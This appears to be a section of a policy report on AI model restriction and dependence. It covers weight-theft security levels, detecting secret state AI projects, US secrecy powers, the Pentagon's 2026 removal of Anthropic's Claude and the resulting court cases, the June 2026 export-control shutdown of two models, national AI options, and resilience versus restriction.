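A single security failure would do the most damage if it exposed a model's weights. The usual starting point for judging how well weights are protected is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND. It defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

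| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

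A company at level 3 should therefore be able to keep its weights from a criminal gang but not from a major intelligence agency. Such an agency would have good reason to try, because the $10 million operation at level 4 would cost less than a tenth of the estimated $115 million in rented computing for GPT-5's training. RAND's researchers thought that level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

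Most public assessments of an AI company's security come from the company itself. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most insiders, but it explicitly did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target Anthropic. It roughly matches RAND's third security level. Mills reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security. The delay suggests that the company thought its earlier defences were too weak for that model, but it does not show how much stronger they became.

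No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring. A state that had stolen a model would want to use it secretly, and the victim would still have its own copy, so nothing would appear to be missing.

### Could a state run a secret project?

A government that wanted to hide an entire AI project would have to conceal its chips, its electricity use and its staff. Training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which would draw 15 to 150 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest that other states could look for such sites by combining supply records, power data, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblower reports.

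The lower end of that range would be much easier to hide. On the assumptions used earlier for Chinese data centres, 10,000 H100s could do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 in about six months. They would draw 15 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory or a large military base. A thousand H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban new training, in about a month. Both figures exclude experiments and failed runs, which could multiply the time. Monitoring electricity use might therefore detect a project trying to overtake the leading companies but miss one willing to stay a generation behind.

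Staff could be harder to hide than chips. *The Closing Window* notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the best models, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them. A drop in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb programme because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Secret projects would be harder to detect in these ways if AI systems took over much of the research.

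Barnett points out that states may already keep many AI chips in military data centres and would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into those or into classified research programmes. Smuggled chips are even harder to find because they leave no ordinary sales records. A government could also train a model secretly in a well-known commercial data centre, since satellite photographs don't show which model is being trained inside.

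The United States or China could probably hide for some time what a state model can do and how it works, particularly if an existing company did the work under contract. Hiding a new project on the scale of the leading companies would be much harder. A country with few chips and few specialists would have to bring in both from abroad, and other governments could notice either.

### Legal powers to silence researchers

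The US government has the most control over research it pays for. It can classify information it owns or controls, and can require people with access to submit their writing for review before publication. Work a private company does for itself is generally outside the classification system. Officials could bring that work into the system by making the company a contractor, if the company agreed.

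Most of the government's other powers have large gaps. Export controls mostly exempt public information, and a company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Fischer and colleagues also considered voluntary screening of papers before publication, which the government has tried in cryptography and biotechnology. They expected few AI researchers to take part unless the dangers became much more immediate, and thought the field was too large to screen except in narrow areas.

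The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. It is better suited to obtaining a model than to keeping one secret. President Biden issued an order under the act in 2023 that required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials could use a similar rule to learn about a model that a company had hidden from everyone else.

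In 2021, Fischer and colleagues could treat open publication as a major obstacle to government secrecy. The leading companies have since become much more guarded, and now suppress some disclosures themselves through confidentiality agreements and dismissals. Trade secret law gives them recourse against employees who steal or leak, but it does not forbid a rival from making the same discovery independently. Some laws also protect employees who speak out. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, for example, covers certain staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

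A born-secret law for AI would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Congress could still expand the government's powers in an emergency, and a court might accept limits on a detailed training recipe that it would reject for a general idea. But no American law could stop researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing the same method if they discovered it themselves.

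## What happens when the restricted model is already built into other systems

Once companies have built a model into their products, withdrawing it disrupts those products and the people who use them. A government can hold back an unreleased model without causing this disruption.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. These figures are a poor measure of dependence, because a firm whose staff ask a chatbot to polish their emails counts the same as a bank whose fraud checks would stop without a model.

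### How long it takes to change models

Some companies can replace a model in hours. If their software sends requests to a hosted model, a programmer can redirect them to another provider and adjust the accompanying instructions. That may be enough for a tool that drafts emails, since a person reads the result. A bank that uses a model to help assess loan applications would first have to test how the new one handles past cases. It may also need a new contract covering its customers' data. Some government buyers need a supplier with security clearance.

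Even two versions of the same model may not be interchangeable. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one Anthropic had adapted for government (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

A company can shorten the delay by testing a second model before it needs one. Suppose it would lose $10,000 a day without its model, would need 180 days to approve a replacement, and expects a cut-off once in 20 years. Its average loss would be $90,000 a year. A standby that takes over within a day would reduce this to $500, so the company should be willing to pay up to $89,500 a year for one.

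Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They say many organisations already do something similar but give no figure. They also cite a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The survey comes from a letter lobbying for such models, and young software companies can probably switch more easily than hospitals or banks.

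Every cut-off gives customers another reason to arrange a standby, so the next one is likely to deny them less.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, could not quickly switch away from Anthropic's Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also became part of Maven, a military data system run by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon used Claude in Maven to analyse intelligence, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report.

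Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the military.

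On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but he gave those that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove the company's products. CEPA, a Washington research institute, says the government had never applied this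 label to an American company.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, even though the Pentagon's leaders had just ordered the model's removal.

Anthropic had no control over the copies of Claude in military systems. A court in California found undisputed evidence that the company could not change the deployed models, shut them down or see what the military asked them. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's only lasting leverage was over future models. Without those, the military's copies would have kept working but gradually become outdated.

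### Seven months to remove one model

Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked it on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. But blocking a model is much easier than replacing it. On 2 March, three days after the announcement, the health department was still telling employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

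The military needed much longer. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret clearance had taken 18 months. Before the military uses a new Claude model, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and try it on prompts that resemble real work. They compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A replacement from another company would presumably need similar checks.

On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, just over seven months after Trump's announcement and about a month after the 180 days ran out. *美 국방부·앤트로픽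 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's general AI platform, such as a ban on building agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

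The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had good enough models. Smaller suppliers also benefited, and Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling defence AI start-ups. The government was less willing to do without Anthropic where it was ahead of its rivals. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos, while the military was still removing Claude.

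Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute. A presidential memorandum in June told national security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. The case shows that a government can remove a supplier from its own systems if it has months to do so, adequate substitutes, and copies of the model that keep running in the meantime. If the Pentagon had used Claude only as an ordinary hosted service, Anthropic could have ended its access much sooner.

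### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), a California judge blocked one designation in March, and the other went to a federal appeals court in Washington under a separate law.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

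The Washington court gave much more weight to the war. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military technology "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. It upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two-judge majority, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that the "continued integration of Claude" was a security risk. A third judge dissented.

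On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before. But any victory would come after the Pentagon had rebuilt its systems around other models, so the switching costs that protected Anthropic for seven months would protect its competitors.

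### What users lost in June 2026

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no transition period when Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June to comply with the Commerce Department's order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the models in production had to stop mid-task. Customers who reached the models through large cloud companies also lost access, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Fable 5 had been released only three days earlier, which limited the damage.

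Some of the affected users were trying to protect computer systems. Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to assess the research that had prompted the order. She concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA. Defenders in allied countries were also affected and had no say in the decision.

President Emmanuel Macron of France quickly warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* describes alarm across French politics. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

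Some members of the G7 group of rich democracies also reportedly discussed a channel for restoring access to trusted partners, according to Chavez (2026) in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*. RUSI, a British defence research institute, says in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that leaders did not discuss the order at their meeting with AI companies and reached no firm conclusion. The two accounts may refer to different conversations.

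In June the European Commission also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It would sort services into four levels by how free they are from foreign control and require public bodies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts this would remove the danger, because a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, models or updates.

Outside Europe, RUSI expects restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Using such models protects countries from an American order, but they would still depend on Chinese companies to release better ones.

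Most G20 members were already spending money on national AI before the June order. The order gave supporters of national AI a concrete example of the risk they had been describing.

### Was Europe the target?

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. According to press reports, American officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and it restricts foreigners. Christakis finds no comparably clear power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Anthropic's shutdown then affected American users as much as European ones.

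This is a good argument about motive, though it depends on anonymous accounts of what officials wanted. American organisations later got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did, which complicates the argument somewhat but doesn't show that officials had planned this when they issued the order.

A foreign hospital also cares less about the motive for a restriction than about whether it can happen again. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real and criticises the secrecy, the lack of consultation and a reported 90-minute ultimatum. He also thinks Europeans would be wrong to respond by refusing to use such models, because their banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do.

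### What smaller states can build

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to training leading models independently. Those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models. Other countries can still do a lot for themselves, much of it fairly cheaply.

| What a state could pay for | Approximate cost | What it would help with |
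|---|---|---|
| Computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign hosted model |
| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Needs that global companies neglect |
| Testing models and training people to use them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Judging which models are good enough |
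| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive information |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips for training leading models | $3 billion to $5 billion, before staff and repeated upgrades | Dependence on foreign developers, but not on foreign chips |

A government also needs its own copy of an open-weight model, because a company that hosts the model can withdraw it like any other service. Running a large model is affordable but not cheap. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3. An eight-chip server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the hardware would cost a few million, before electricity, staff and spare capacity.

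Britain has chosen roughly this approach. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and it has strong research and testing institutions. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Smaller countries can share costs, as European states do through joint supercomputers, though they then have to agree on who gets to use the machines.

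Larger budgets do not necessarily bring independence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It still relies on American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get them. In a CNAS index, about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners were American.

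National computing can therefore keep essential services running after a cut-off, but with older or weaker models. Continued access to the best models depends on diplomacy. Chavez proposes that the United States promise trusted partners clear grounds for any cut-off, advance notice, and continued service for essential systems such as health care. American officials have already called their promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad". But a later administration could reverse such a promise unless Congress wrote it into law, and few governments would rely on it to keep their hospitals running without a fallback.

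### Resilience and restriction

Another response is to make society better able to withstand harmful uses of AI, whoever has the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will matter more to its effects.

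Evidence on how quickly capabilities spread supports much of this. If an open-weight model can match a restricted one within months, a bank cannot rely on the restriction for long and will have to fix its software anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise argue that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security from improving basic protections than from training its own model. The attacks they reviewed mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

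The case for restriction is strongest when an attack could do severe damage before defenders have time to respond. In software, a restriction can then give defenders time to become more resilient. Suppose defenders get a new ability now and attackers get it in 120 days. A hospital that can find and fix its flaws in 30 days will be ready, but one that takes a year will be exposed for about eight months. Both hospitals get the same delay, but only the first has the staff and systems to finish its repairs in that time.

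The two approaches conflict when a restriction takes a model away from defenders as well as attackers, as the June order did. Selective access avoids some of that harm, but large companies are more likely to get it than rural hospitals, which may need the most help. Executive Order 14409's provisions for smaller institutions were meant to address this.

Resilience can also make restriction less disruptive. A hospital with a tested standby model would lose little if the government withdrew its main one for two weeks, so officials could act on a serious warning without endangering patients. Against some dangers, though, defenders can do much less with the extra time that restriction gives them. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but doctors have no comparable way to protect millions of people from a new toxin. When an AI ability creates dangers of this kind,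 even a few months' delay may justify serious disruption, and resilience alone is a weaker substitute for restriction.
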